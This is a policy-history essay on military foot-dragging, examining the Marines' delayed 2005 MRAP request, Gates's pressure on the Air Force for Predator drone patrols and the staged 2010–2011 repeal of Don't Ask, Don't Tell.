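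This history makes it hard to blame only a few officials in Quantico. But service culture can't be the whole explanation, since the Marine Corps had approved the 27 engineer vehicles in about a month. It was apparently willing to buy MRAPs for specialists but much less willing to make them ordinary transport. Lamb and colleagues also write that the Corps decided to wait for a future vehicle that would combine protection with mobility. Gayl's explanation is similar, although the inspector general found no record of a formal decision on the request.

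The Marine Corps said industry couldn't have built the trucks in time. In May 2005 the Corps ordered 122 MRAPs for bomb-disposal teams, and delivery took 13 months. Of the nine manufacturers it hired in January 2007, four delivered late or failed to meet the contract. The inspector general accepted that no company had a large production line ready in early 2005, but argued that manufacturers would have expanded sooner if the Corps had shown that it wanted the trucks. Between 2005 and 2006 the Systems Command had tried to build up capacity at only one company.

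With so few factories, 1,169 MRAPs probably could not have reached Iraq within a year. But the shortage was a poor reason for the working group to stop work, because a council that knew about it could have ordered fewer vehicles, paid for new production lines, or told the Marines in Iraq that they would have to wait.

The argument continued long after the war. Steve Chill, a retired Marine who had taken part in the decisions, wrote a study arguing that the Corps had not dragged its feet. In *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, Lamb (2017) replied that Chill had misrepresented the history, and blamed bureaucratic inertia for a long delay that ended only when Gates intervened.

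### Comparing the case with foot-dragging

The staff's conduct fits the definition of foot-dragging, except that no civilian had ordered the staff to buy MRAPs. In 2004 the deputy secretary of defense had told the Pentagon to buy urgently needed equipment faster, but didn't say which equipment. Rumsfeld specifically prioritized armored Humvees, and the Corps bought them.

The other three conditions hold fairly well. The request named suitable vehicles and described the protection they needed to give, so the staff could understand it. The staff could also have done more, by taking a recommendation to the council even if it opposed the purchase. Nobody openly refused the request. If the staff had told the Marines in Iraq in August 2005 that the request would not go ahead, the Marines could have used the new joint procedure that summer, as they did successfully the following year.

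The services largely carried out the directive that Secretary of Defense Gates issued in May 2007. Their earlier reluctance allows a useful comparison between the periods before and after it. Once Gates took a personal interest and Congress provided the money, the Pentagon found ways around shortages that had seemed to justify waiting. But the threat had also grown by then, and new contracts were already in place, so Gates's order doesn't explain the whole difference.

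### Whether the services' doubts were sound

A service that delays a bad purchase may save money and even lives, so it matters whether MRAPs were worth buying. Some outside experts doubted it at the time. In *Of IEDs and MRAPs* (2007), a paper for the think tank CSBA, Andrew Krepinevich and Dakota Wood warned against treating a crash program as a simple solution and urged the Pentagon to consider how the trucks would affect the mission in Iraq and US forces' ability to fight elsewhere. The trucks were less stable than Humvees and handled poorly in narrow streets and on rough ground.

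The claims for MRAPs' safety were impressive but inconsistent. The inspector general said they were four to five times safer than armored Humvees, while Pentagon official Ashton Carter said that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees, according to Breaking Defense (2012). Diplomatic Courier gives casualty rates of 6% for troops in MRAPs, 15% in Abrams tanks and 22% in armored Humvees. The Pentagon once estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives, but later told USA Today that this was an overstatement and gave a figure of just over 2,000 for Afghanistan.

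Lamb and colleagues report that bombs caused almost 60% of American casualties in Iraq when MRAPs began arriving in large numbers in November 2007, and about 5% a year later. But American strategy had changed in the meantime and violence had fallen sharply, so the trucks may not have caused most of the drop in bombs' share of casualties.

In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan tried to isolate the trucks' effect on deaths. They used 71 months of data on roughly a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theater and compared each unit's monthly deaths with the vehicles it had. They adjusted for lasting differences between units and for changes in the fighting in each province. The Pentagon made them replace the vehicles' names with Types 1, 2 and 3, but in a later *Foreign Affairs* article,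 quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, they identify MRAPs as the most heavily protected type.

Replacing the lightest vehicles with the medium type saved lives in infantry units, at a cost of between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Rohlfs and Sullivan preferred estimates near the low end, well below the $7.5 million at which economists commonly value preventing one death. Replacing medium vehicles with the heaviest type did not noticeably reduce deaths further. The result favors armored Humvees, which the Marines chose in 2005 instead of mine-resistant vehicles.

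The extra cost makes this test hard to pass. Rohlfs and Sullivan put the cost of a three-year deployment at $345,000 for a medium vehicle and $780,000 for a heavy one, a difference of $435,000. At $7.5 million per life, the Army would have to save one more life over three years for every 17 medium vehicles it replaced with heavy ones. For 9,000 vehicles, that comes to about 520 lives, or more than 14 a month. Few vehicles could save that many lives once the fighting had died down, however well they protected their crews.

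The study and the casualty rates can both be right, because they measure different things. A soldier may be much safer in an MRAP when a bomb goes off, but his battalion's deaths will hardly change if few bombs are going off. Units may also use their vehicles differently once they have better-protected trucks. Rohlfs and Sullivan found that armored and cavalry units with such trucks used their tracked vehicles less, which increased their deaths.

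Gates replied that nobody could calculate how many lives MRAPs had saved, but that he had no doubt it was thousands, because troops had told him so. The Pentagon said classified data unavailable to the two economists showed that the trucks used in Afghanistan were worth the cost. Outsiders can't check those data, and the soldiers Gates relied on had survived attacks in MRAPs and couldn't know what would have happened to them in a Humvee.

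Rohlfs and Sullivan acknowledge that their study doesn't count benefits such as more successful missions or fewer attacks. More importantly for the 2005 request, the heaviest vehicles arrived during a relatively safe period. Rohlfs and Sullivan found "very suggestive evidence" that these vehicles would have been worth their cost in heavier fighting. American deaths from roadside bombs were rising in 2005 and 2006, when Hejlik's trucks might have begun to arrive. The services therefore had better reason to doubt buying thousands of MRAPs after 2007 than buying 1,169 in 2005.

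## Rationing through standards and priorities: surveillance drones for Iraq

In the summer of 2007, soon after he made mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, Robert Gates began asking the Air Force for more surveillance drones over Iraq and Afghanistan. The Marines' request for trucks had gone two years without civilian backing, but Gates, a civilian, ordered the drones himself and specified numbers and dates. The Air Force accepted all his orders and met the deadlines. Yet in April 2008 Gates complained in public that getting surveillance aircraft into the war had been "like pulling teeth".

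The Predator, a drone that sends live video to troops on the ground and can fire missiles, was the aircraft in most demand. The Air Force let only qualified pilots fly it, and most of those pilots were needed in other aircraft. Even when the Air Force sincerely agreed to a commander's request for more Predators, the commander could still have to wait for crews.

### What a patrol needs

The Air Force counts Predators in patrols, or orbits. One patrol keeps a drone on watch around the clock, every day of the year. Jean, in *Spreading wing*, a magazine report from the drones' main base in Nevada, described what that takes:

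- three or four aircraft, since a single one can't stay up indefinitely;
- two ground stations, one near the war zone for takeoff and landing and one in the United States for flying the mission;
- about 50 people overseas, who maintain, launch and land the aircraft;
- about 30 people in the United States, who fly the missions and run the operations center.

A crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras. A Predator can fly for up to 24 hours, so several crews take turns. Each patrol also needs satellite links to control the aircraft and carry the video, and analysts to interpret what it collects. Wolf (2009), an Air Force officer, wrote in *ISR* that the tightest limit was people, from pilots to analysts, and that satellite capacity was saturated.

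A Predator needs a crew to send video, so the number of aircraft is a poor measure of what troops get. In the spring of 2008 the Air Force kept 24 patrols going with 76 combat aircraft, about three for each patrol instead of the usual four, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator combat air patrols double in 1 year*. Flying them from the United States helped, because the Air Force could then commit 85% of its Predators to combat, compared with about 30% when whole units took turns overseas.

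Wolf warned that patrols are also an imperfect measure. They are easy to count, but a drone can circle all day over the wrong neighborhood. For Gates's purposes, though, counting patrols was much more useful than counting drones. He said the military had more than 5,000 drones, but only about 100 were Predators.

### The pilot rule

The Air Force took its Predator pilots from fighters, bombers and transports. They had already completed its long pilot training, and then spent a few months learning to fly the drone. After nearly three years on Predators they returned to crewed aircraft, according to StrategyPage's unsigned article *The Revolving Door for Predator Pilots* (2007). The Army let warrant officers and sergeants fly its drones, and the CIA used civilians, as *An In-depth Review of Duty by Robert Gates* (2015) points out.

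General Norton Schwartz, who became the Air Force's chief of staff in 2008, gave two reasons for the rule. Predator crews had to make quick decisions about firing weapons, and the aircraft flew through airspace where American and international rules required an instrument-qualified pilot. Non-pilots in the Air Force already flew its small, low-altitude drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rethinking UAV Operations* reports both reasons and adds that the Air Force had named the supply of trained pilots as a limit on how fast it could field drones.

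The crew figures show the effect. In 2007 the Air Force flew 12 patrols, was adding three, and planned to keep 160 crews for the 15, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force chief of staff initiates MQ-1 Predator plus-up*. At that rate, about 10.7 crews per patrol (160 ÷ 15), 24 patrols would need 96 more crews. StrategyPage reported that the Air Force planned to train 120 crews in 2007. If each crew stayed three years, about 53 of the 160 would leave every year, leaving a net gain of 67. The table shows how long it would take to add the 96 crews at that pace, and how long if the Air Force trained more people or stopped letting them leave.

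| Crews trained per year | Crews leaving per year | Net gain per year | Time to add 96 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 53 | 67 | 17 months |
| 160 | 53 | 107 | 11 months |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | 10 months |
| 160 | 0 | 160 | 7 months |

The Air Force ended up doing both. The figures are rough because the Air Force's release gives 160 as the total number of crews, while another account gives 160 as the number trained each year, and one of the two may contain a mix-up. StrategyPage put the total at nearly 200 in April 2007. If each patrol needs more crews, every row gets longer, but the order of the rows stays the same.

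In this example, keeping people in the job helps slightly more than raising training by a third. The pilot rule did some of its damage by making people harder to keep. The Predator force borrowed its pilots from squadrons that expected them back, whereas an operator trained only for drones would have had no earlier flying job to return to.

But dropping the rule in 2007 would not have produced many patrols by the following summer. Beginners need more training than experienced pilots, and as late as August 2008 the Air Force had only one training unit for these drones, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force World* reports. The rule probably explains why crews were scarce when Gates arrived better than it explains how quickly he could get new ones.

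The Army's later record gives the standard some support. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported that a 2015 Army review found more mishaps in drone units than with other aircraft, and that Army officials partly blamed poor training. But drone operators can be trained well without having flown a bomber first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force later started to train officers with no flight experience to fly Predators, and said it would "work the FAA issues", meaning the civilian aviation regulator's rules. So although the airspace rules had sounded like an outside obstacle, the Air Force thought it could satisfy them in another way.

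### What Gates asked for

The Pentagon's joint requirements council had already set a target of 21 patrols by October 2009. Gates then raised the pace three times, by the account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Changing Goal Line*:

1. In July 2007 he asked for the 21 patrols a year early, by October 2008. The Air Force delayed upgrades, used backup equipment, trained more crews and held existing ones over to help teach. (Its own announcement gave the credit for the faster schedule to its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, and did not mention Gates.)
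2. In September he asked for 18 patrols by November. The Air Force got there by cutting back tests and calling on reservists and former Predator crews.
3. In January 2008 he ordered 24 patrols by 1 June, more than the council had ever approved. The Air Force started the 24th on 1 May.

In his memoir, *Duty*, Gates writes that the Air Force had eight patrols in 2007 and "no plans to increase those numbers", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gates Versus the Air Force* (2014). The Air Force counted 12, and the council's target shows that it did plan to add more, though much more slowly than Gates wanted.

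| Date | Patrols |
|---|---|
| Mid-2007 | 12 |
| November 2007 | 18 |
| Late April 2008 | 23 |
| 1 May 2008 | 24 |
| December 2008 | 32 |
| 2009 | 35 |

The last row includes four patrols by the Reaper, a newer and larger drone, one of them with a British crew.

### The speech and the task force

On 21 April 2008, Gates told officers at the Air War College in Alabama that he had been "wrestling for months" to get more surveillance aircraft to the war, and that people were "stuck in old ways of doing business". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gates' "Maxwell Speech"* (2008) prints long excerpts from the speech. Gates acknowledged that the services had doubled this surveillance capability in recent months but said it was "still not good enough". He recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force would not help pay for an aircraft without a pilot. He also suggested rethinking "which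 missions require certified pilots and which do not".

Gates announced a task force on surveillance, modeled on the one he had set up for mine-resistant trucks. Brad Berkson, the Pentagon's director of program analysis, chaired it. Its members came from the services, the Joint Staff, and the intelligence and budget offices, according to *Gates Forms Task Force to Promote Intelligence, Surveillance for Warfighters* (2008). The Associated Press' *Pentagon chief says Air Force should do more* (2008) reported that Berkson was to brief Gates regularly and make recommendations at 30, 60 and 90 days.

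The task force had to list every surveillance aircraft the services owned and look for ways to get more out of those already in the war. Flight International reported that Gates wanted it to challenge the services over aircraft they held back for training. This was a good target, because a secretary can't judge a service's claim that training needs leave it with no aircraft to spare until someone outside the service has counted the aircraft and the instructors.

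Gates's earlier orders deserve more of the credit for the jump in patrols than his speech does. A commentary in Airforce Technology credited the speech, claiming that the Air Force had more than doubled its coverage in the six weeks after it. But The Christian Science Monitor's *In push for drones, Gates labors to change Pentagon* reported 23 patrols the week after the speech, so almost all of the increase had come before it.

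The speech and the task force probably had more effect. By October 2008 the Air Force was preparing to send about three dozen small crewed propeller planes with surveillance equipment, and the Army was sending a new surveillance unit to Afghanistan. The Christian Science Monitor's *U.S. military to deploy more surveillance planes to Afghanistan* attributes both moves to Gates's criticism. The small planes still needed pilots, but they gave commanders another source of video while the Air Force trained more drone crews.

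### The Air Force's defense

The Air Force's leaders thought the criticism unfair, and they had several answers.

They said a bigger surge would use up the people needed to train the next crews. The Air Force had already frozen Predator crews in their jobs and mobilized reservists. In January 2008 it offered an "all-in" plan that would have sent everything to the war and broken the training system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon rejected the plan. Moseley says he volunteered to close the Predator school and put its instructors on combat missions, although the Air Force would have needed five or six years to recover.

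They also pointed out that patrols had already doubled, and that factory output also limited the supply of drones. Moseley says he offered to buy every Predator the manufacturer could make. By April 2008, about 88% of the Air Force's drones were deployed.

Moseley and Michael Wynne, the civilian Secretary of the Air Force, insisted that Gates's speech had been about all the services. They wrote to their airmen that the press had misrepresented his remarks. Their letter, published in the Kaiserslautern American as *To America's Airmen*, quotes Gates's assurance that the speech was "not a dig at the Air Force at all".

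Finally, they asked why Gates was not harder on the Army. Its battalions owned their own drones, a smaller type called the Shadow, and took them home at the end of a tour. Wynne complained that Gates "didn't beat up the Army", which had almost 1,000 Shadows. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2014) claimed that the Army had enough drones sitting at its bases to fly more patrols than the Air Force could with the drones Gates was telling it to buy. The article's only source for this is an unnamed participant in a meeting.

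The record fully supports the claim about doubling, which Gates conceded in the speech. It also supports the warning about training, because instructors who are flying combat missions can't train new crews, and a force that loses a third of its crews each year shrinks quickly without replacements. Moseley's offer to close the school is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks, because no sensible secretary would have accepted it. The Air Force also had less disruptive options, such as freezing assignments, but took them only as Gates's deadlines approached.

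Gates's words support the claim that he meant all the services. He said "our services", and his press secretary confirmed that he was criticizing the military as a whole. But he chose an Air Force audience, an old story about that service and a rule that mattered mainly to it, so most listeners would have known that he chiefly meant the Air Force.

The complaint about the Army seems partly justified. An Army general said in April 2008 that units brought very few drones home, but by October the Army was sending more Shadows to the war and modifying them to fly longer. But the Army's conduct doesn't excuse the Air Force's, and a thousand small drones could not simply replace Predators. As in other rivalries between services, each readily told Gates what the other was holding back. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which took the Air Force's side, belongs to an association that supports airmen.

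Judged by the four conditions, the Air Force did not drag its feet on the specific orders of 2007 and 2008. Gates set numerical targets with deadlines, and it met them, in one case a month early. It could perhaps have moved faster, but only by further harming testing, upgrades and training.

The pilot rule is a harder case. It held down supply, because the Air Force could have trained other people to fly Predators years earlier. But Gates's orders set the number of patrols and let the Air Force decide who would fly them. Even in the speech, he only invited officers to rethink the matter. Without an order to change the rule, the Air Force was entitled to keep it, and many of its officers probably believed in it. A standard of this kind is especially hard for a superior to handle, because subordinates can meet every target he sets while the standard still limits which targets are possible.

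### The dismissals of June 2008

On 5 June 2008, six weeks after the speech, Gates announced the resignations of Wynne and Moseley. No one had ever removed a service's civilian secretary and uniformed chief at the same time. Many people assumed that drones were part of the reason.

Gates gave the Air Force's handling of nuclear weapons as his reason. In August 2007 a bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear missiles that its crew believed to be unarmed, and nobody noticed the mistake for hours. In March 2008 the Pentagon learned that it had mistakenly shipped four fuse assemblies for nuclear missiles to Taiwan. Gates asked Admiral Kirkland Donald, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, to investigate. Donald found that the Air Force's nuclear standards had been eroding for about a decade and that its leaders had not dealt with the problem.

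In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008), reporters asked Gates whether his criticism over drones had played a part. He replied that he had based his decision "entirely on Admiral Donald's report". Four days later, according to Dorfner's *SECDEF visits ACC; discusses leadership changes, praises Airmen* (2008), he told airmen in Virginia that the report had not been the "last straw", and that without its findings the two men would have kept their jobs. In his memoir he denies firing them for "foot-dragging on ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance).

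Others doubt that this was the whole story. Wynne stressed his disagreements with Gates over the budget and the F-22, an expensive fighter that Gates wanted to stop buying. *Gates Versus the Air Force* treats the nuclear incidents as a convenient excuse. Lynch, in a more moderate account from the National Defense University's press, writes that Gates had already lost confidence in the two men because they pushed for the fighter and seemed uninterested in fighting insurgents, and that the nuclear findings made matters worse.

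Gates's statements and Lynch's account can be reconciled. Even if the two men would have kept their jobs without Donald's report, Gates might have forgiven leaders he trusted more for the failures it described, and the dispute over drones may have reduced his trust in them. There is no good evidence that drones were the main reason for their removal, and even the critics who reject Gates's explanation usually point to the F-22.

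Whether the dismissals deterred other officers may have depended less on the true reason for them than on what those officers believed. The commentary in Airforce Technology accepted that the dismissals were about nuclear weapons, but concluded that refusing to rethink old assumptions under Gates would probably lead to "the unemployment office". An officer who drew the same conclusion had a new reason to find more drone crews.

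### More patrols and tired crews

The Air Force had warned in early 2008 that it could keep up the surge only until early 2009, when its mobilized National Guard crews would have to go home. Instead, the number of patrols kept rising. It passed 30 that winter, and by 2009 the Pentagon was aiming for 50 by 2011. According to Wolf, Gates had raised the possibility of 75. The warning was too pessimistic about patrols, partly because the Air Force removed some of the limits it was based on. It planned to train 240 crews in fiscal year 2009, up from 160, and opened the job to officers who were not pilots.

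Schwartz told President George W. Bush in 2008 that the Air Force would go from 300 drone pilots to 1,100. Soon, for the first time, the Air Force was training more people in a year to fly Predators and Reapers (240) than to fly fighters and bombers (214), Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Gates changed his tone too, later saying that the Air Force had "significantly expanded its capability", the magazine reported.

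The warning about strain proved more accurate. Jean found that the Nevada base was still short of crews in 2009 and that drone operators had one of the most stressful jobs in the Air Force. The GAO later reported that the Air Force had more than quadrupled the number of drone pilots it required since 2008 and had struggled to find enough. Some of the shortage arose because demand grew faster than any school could train people.

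The job's low standing can't have helped. Gates accused the Air Force of letting its pilots know that flying a drone would do less for their careers than flying a real airplane. Years later the Air Force was trying to raise drone pilots' promotion rates but had not analyzed why those rates were low, according to a GAO summary that UAS Vision reprinted as *US Government Accountability Office Report Suggests Better Management of RPA Crews*.

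## Studying, training and certifying first: the end of Don't Ask, Don't Tell

Robert Gates had pushed the services to field mine-resistant trucks and drones faster. But when Barack Obama set out in January 2010 to end the ban on openly gay servicemembers, Gates agreed with the aim and asked for time. The Pentagon studied the question until the end of November, and Congress delayed repeal until three senior leaders had certified that the forces were ready. The ban ended on 20 September 2011, 272 days after Obama signed the law repealing it.

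A service that wants to delay an order can ask for a study, then for training, then for proof that the training worked, though each request may also be sensible. Civilians asked for most of the preparation for ending Don't Ask, Don't Tell, so it is doubtful that the delay was foot-dragging.

### Open opposition in 1993

Bill Clinton met the Joint Chiefs about the ban on 25 January 1993, five days after taking office. *Repealing Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell* (Lowrey, 2021) draws on the White House record of that meeting and interviews with former chiefs. General Colin Powell, the chairman, offered to stop asking recruits about their sexuality. The Marine commandant, General Carl Mundy, accepted that but opposed any other change, and compared declaring oneself gay to declaring oneself a Nazi. When the Navy's chief said he was uncomfortable disagreeing with the president, Clinton replied that the chiefs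 could give Congress their views as long as they told him first.

The chiefs could be frank because Congress was on their side. The White House, the chiefs and Les Aspin, the secretary of defense, all knew that the administration would lose an early Senate vote. Clinton put off a decision for six months and Aspin commissioned two studies. The Rand Corporation concluded that the military should treat sexual orientation as irrelevant and hold everyone to the same standards of conduct. A group of senior officers concluded that "all homosexuality is incompatible with military service".

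Clinton announced a compromise in July 1993. The military would not ask servicemembers about their orientation, but it would still discharge those who engaged in homosexual conduct, which normally included saying that they were gay. Congress then wrote the ban into law, and Clinton signed it on 30 November. The policy became known as Don't Ask, Don't Tell.

The chiefs opposed Clinton openly, so this was not foot-dragging. But their success made the ban harder to remove, because only Congress or the courts could undo the law. A later president could not end the ban with an order to the services, as Truman had tried to end unequal treatment in 1948.

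### The review of 2010

Obama promised in his State of the Union address on 27 January 2010 to work with Congress and the military to repeal the law that year. On 2 February Gates told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the question was how the military should prepare, not whether it should. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, added that he personally thought gay people should be able to serve openly. Mullen had not warned the service chiefs, who were angry. General George Casey, the Army's chief, called him to ask how he could recommend a policy without knowing its effect on the military.

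On 2 March Gates told Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and General Carter Ham, the Army's commander in Europe, to lead a review. According to the Department of Defense's *Support Plan for Implementation* (2010), he wanted an assessment of the issues repeal would raise and a plan for carrying it out, and he expected both by the beginning of December.

Westat, a private research company, helped collect the evidence for the review, and Gates doubled the planned size of the main survey to 400,000 people.

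| Method | Invited, or meetings held | Replies or participants |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of servicemembers | 400,000 people | 115,052 |
| Survey of spouses | 150,186 people | 44,266 |
| Comments left online | Open to the force and families | 72,384 |
| Large forums for servicemembers | 81 meetings | 24,300 |
| Small focus groups for servicemembers | 119 meetings | 1,428 |
| Confidential online conversations | Open to servicemembers | 2,691 |

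The servicemembers' questionnaire had 103 questions and took about half an hour. The researchers invited extra junior enlisted people because they expected that group to reply less often. Rand separately surveyed gay, lesbian and bisexual servicemembers. It found them through advocacy groups and then through the respondents' contacts.

Lowrey writes that Army combat units and the Marine Corps tended to expect repeal to make units less effective. Among the other servicemembers and the spouses, 70% expected a neutral or positive effect on cohesion. Johnson and Ham concluded that repeal might cause limited disruption at first but posed little risk to the military's overall readiness.

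The survey had two serious weaknesses. About 71% of the servicemembers invited did not reply, and those who did had to log in with their military identity cards. One congressman argued that opponents of repeal had stayed silent because they didn't trust the promise of anonymity. Some may have had reason to be careful. In March, after Lieutenant General Benjamin Mixon published a letter urging opponents to make their views known, Mullen responded publicly that officers who strongly disagreed with a policy should "vote with your feet". Yet most of the people who attended meetings or commented online opposed repeal. Gates thought these volunteers were a poor guide to general opinion. The survey was a better one because the researchers chose whom to invite, but with so few replies the true figure could be well above or below 70%.

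The survey's other weakness was that respondents could only predict what would happen. General James Amos, who became the Marines' commandant in October 2010, later suggested that combat Marines had opposed repeal because they weren't sure what to expect. The researchers also did not ask respondents whether Congress should repeal the law. Senator John McCain found this incredible, but Mullen said asking the troops would amount to letting them vote on policy. Gates asked if anyone would poll soldiers on whether they wanted 15-month tours.

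### The bargain over certification

By the spring of 2010, supporters of repeal were worried about waiting for the review, because the Democrats might lose seats in November and nobody knew what the review would conclude. The Servicemembers Legal Defense Network, which campaigned for gay troops, pressed Obama to support repeal in that year's defense bill. Gates objected that the administration had promised to hear the troops first. He told Obama that this promise had secured the chiefs' cooperation.

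In late May the White House, the Pentagon and Democrats in Congress agreed that Congress could vote before the review was finished. But repeal would take effect only 60 days after the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman certified that the Pentagon had the necessary policies and regulations ready, and that carrying them out was consistent with readiness, effectiveness, unit cohesion, recruiting and retention.

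Senator Robert Byrd wanted the 60 days so that the next Congress, which would meet in January 2011, could reconsider repeal before it took effect. By the time the leaders certified in July 2011, that Congress had been sitting for more than six months. The waiting period no longer served Byrd's purpose, but the law still required it.

Gates called the terms minimally acceptable. Mullen valued certification because it let him refuse if he thought the force wasn't ready. The service chiefs wrote to McCain on or before 26 May to oppose any vote until the review was complete. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, later described the letters as an effort to reassert the other chiefs' role after Mullen's testimony.

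A Republican filibuster blocked the defense bill, so the Senate had the review's findings before it voted. The chiefs testified on 3 December and gave quite different advice:

| Officer | Advice |
|---|---|
| General James Cartwright, vice chairman | Repeal now; war would keep the forces focused |
| Admiral Gary Roughead, Navy | Repeal now; the risk was low |
| Admiral Robert Papp, Coast Guard | Ready to repeal |
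| General Norton Schwartz, Air Force | Start training at once if the law passed, but certify in 2012 |
| General George Casey, Army | Wait; the Army was already stretched by war |
| General James Amos, Marine Corps | Wait until Marines were no longer fighting |

The service chiefs all said they could carry out repeal if Congress ordered it, and that they didn't need to be among the people who certified it. Obama, Gates and Mullen, who would certify it, already supported repeal, so the chiefs most worried about it would have no veto.

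The chiefs may have felt pressed to go along. Each had 90 seconds to give Obama his views in the Oval Office on 29 November, and Casey took the setting as an attempt to intimidate them. Papp later claimed that Obama had simply told them what he wanted done, but neither Mullen nor Casey remembered such a confrontation. These recollections date from years later and appear in an official history whose foreword presents the episode as proof of the Joint Chiefs' strength as an institution.

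Johnson and Ham published their review on time, on 30 November. The Senate passed repeal by 65 votes to 31 on 18 December, less than three weeks before the session was due to end, and Obama signed it on 22 December. Republicans took control of the House in January, so a review that ran two months late could have stopped repeal for years. If the officers on Johnson and Ham's staff had wanted to kill repeal quietly, delaying the review would have been their best chance.

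### From signature to the end of the ban

The 272 days after the signing fall into three stages:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the plan | 22 December 2010 to 11 February 2011 | 51 |
| Training and final checks | 11 February to 22 July 2011 | 161 |
| Waiting period | 22 July to 20 September 2011 | 60 |

The Pentagon had begun planning by October 2010 but considered it inappropriate to train the force for repeal before Congress had acted. On 28 January 2011 Gates gave officials a week to supply the services with revised policies and training materials. He also required the whole department to complete the steps toward repeal at the same time. This kept the rules the same across the services, but it meant that repeal would have to wait for the slowest one.

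The services received the final plan on 11 February, with orders to report progress by 1 March. By the end of February all of them had begun training a force of about 2.2 million, including reservists. They divided it into three groups:

1. specialists such as recruiters, lawyers, chaplains and investigators, who would have to apply the new rules;
2. commanders and other senior leaders, who would have to enforce standards of conduct;
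3. everyone else, who needed to know the rules and how to behave.

Instructors told servicemembers that they could keep their religious and moral beliefs but had to respect gay colleagues. Objecting to serving with them would not get anyone out of the military early. Most rules on dress, public affection and harassment needed little or no change.

Gates held monthly meetings to check progress. In April Amos told the House Armed Services Committee that he was more comfortable with repeal than before, because there hadn't been the "recalcitrant pushback" he might have expected. Late in June the Pentagon asked senior leaders for letters stating whether they were ready. All 18 letters had arrived by 8 July, and all were favorable. General James Mattis, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, wrote only that he was as prepared as he could be. Leon Panetta, who had replaced Gates on 1 July,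 signed the certification with Mullen on 21 July, and Obama signed it the next day.

The delay harmed gay servicemembers less than its length suggests. In October 2010 a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to stop enforcing the ban, but a higher court suspended her order eight days later. Gates then required a service secretary to approve every discharge in coordination with two senior Pentagon officials. He later said this had amounted to suspending the policy. But the law remained in force, and Gates warned servicemembers that changing their conduct before repeal could still have consequences.

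### Whether the training was needless

On 19 December 2010, the day after the Senate vote, the Palm Center, a research institute that had worked for repeal, published *Military Training Can Be Accomplished Quickly* (Freed 2010). The study called the Pentagon's expected request for up to a year "suspiciously dilatory". It compared the repeal training with earlier programs and argued that training had not delayed a new policy in any of them.

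When the Pentagon lifted its restrictions on social media in February 2010, the Marine Corps implemented the change about a month later with a message. After the court's order in October 2010, recruiters had instructions within three days to accept openly gay applicants. New rules on sexual assault took effect in January 2005, and the services trained more than a million people during the rest of that year. Britain had ended its ban on gay servicemembers with a briefing pack for commanders.

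The Army's suicide-prevention program is the closest match in scale. On 6 February 2009 the Army ordered every soldier, including those in war zones, to attend two to four hours of training in the month starting on 15 February. This shows that a service can reach almost everyone in about five weeks. A second round of teaching took another four months and ended on 15 July. The two rounds together took 150 days, not much less than the 161 days between the repeal plan and certification. So the services were not unusually slow at training people for repeal, but it was unusual that the new policy had to wait until they had finished.

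Freed also cites the start of Don't Ask, Don't Tell itself. Aspin issued its instructions on 21 December 1993 and the policy took effect on 5 February 1994, which left 46 days for any training. The results count against haste. Lowrey reports that in 2000 the Pentagon's inspector general published a survey of more than 71,500 servicemembers, in which 57% said they had never had formal training on the policy. In the same survey, 80% said they had heard antigay remarks in the previous year. But the 1994 policy was also much more confusing than repeal, because it distinguished being gay from saying so and from acting on it, and more training might not have fixed the confusion.

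Training can drag on when it has no deadline. A course on human trafficking took half an hour, yet nearly four years after a presidential directive the Air Force had trained only 80% of its people. Freed blames vague instructions, weak support from commanders and missing deadlines. Gates avoided most of these mistakes in 2011 by setting dates and checking progress every month. The comparison supports the way he ran the training, but it doesn't show that repeal had to wait for it.

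Faculty and staff at the service academies wrote papers for the review, and the Department of Defense summarized their advice in its plan. They thought some training would be necessary, but that most of it could go into existing courses and that extra layers of management would slow the change.

The essential message also seems to have been short. On 12 July 2011, days before certification, Johnson warned Panetta that the Pentagon still had no single, comprehensive statement on the new status of gay servicemembers, although the services had been training for months. The statement he wanted appeared on 20 September in a one-page memo, which said that sexual orientation could not affect recruitment, promotion or other personnel decisions.

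The best argument for going slowly is that it won over the people who had to make repeal work. Gates believed that the promise of a review had kept the chiefs from fighting Obama as they had fought Clinton. They kept arguing, but in 2010 none of them tried to organize Congress against the president as much as the chiefs of 1993 could have. Amos, who had been the most outspoken opponent, released a video in January 2011 saying he would personally oversee repeal in the Marine Corps.

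This argument is stronger for the review than for the training. On 3 December, after the review but before the training began, all the chiefs promised to carry out repeal. They might well have kept that promise if Gates had given them three months instead of seven. But an early incident in a combat unit would have given opponents in the new House a reason to intervene, and Gates may have thought a few months' delay was a small drawback if it prevented that.

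### The first year without the ban

After repeal, military leaders reported almost no effects. In November 2011 Amos, who had just visited Marines in Afghanistan and aboard a ship, called the change a "non-event" and said his worry about combat units had been "misplaced". In September 2012 the Pentagon asked service chiefs, service secretaries and combatant commanders to assess repeal's effects on readiness, effectiveness, cohesion, recruiting and retention. The combatant commanders reported no impact on any of them. General Martin Dempsey, Mullen's successor, agreed in January 2013.

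These assessments are weaker evidence than controlled research. Commanders were judging a change that they or their predecessors had certified as safe, and they had little reason to report problems. The ban also ended everywhere on the same day, so there were no units still under it for comparison. Small effects on recruiting or on particular units could have escaped notice. But a serious loss of cohesion in combat would have been hard to hide, especially while Republican members of Congress were looking for one. Amos's statement is more credible because he was admitting that he had been wrong.

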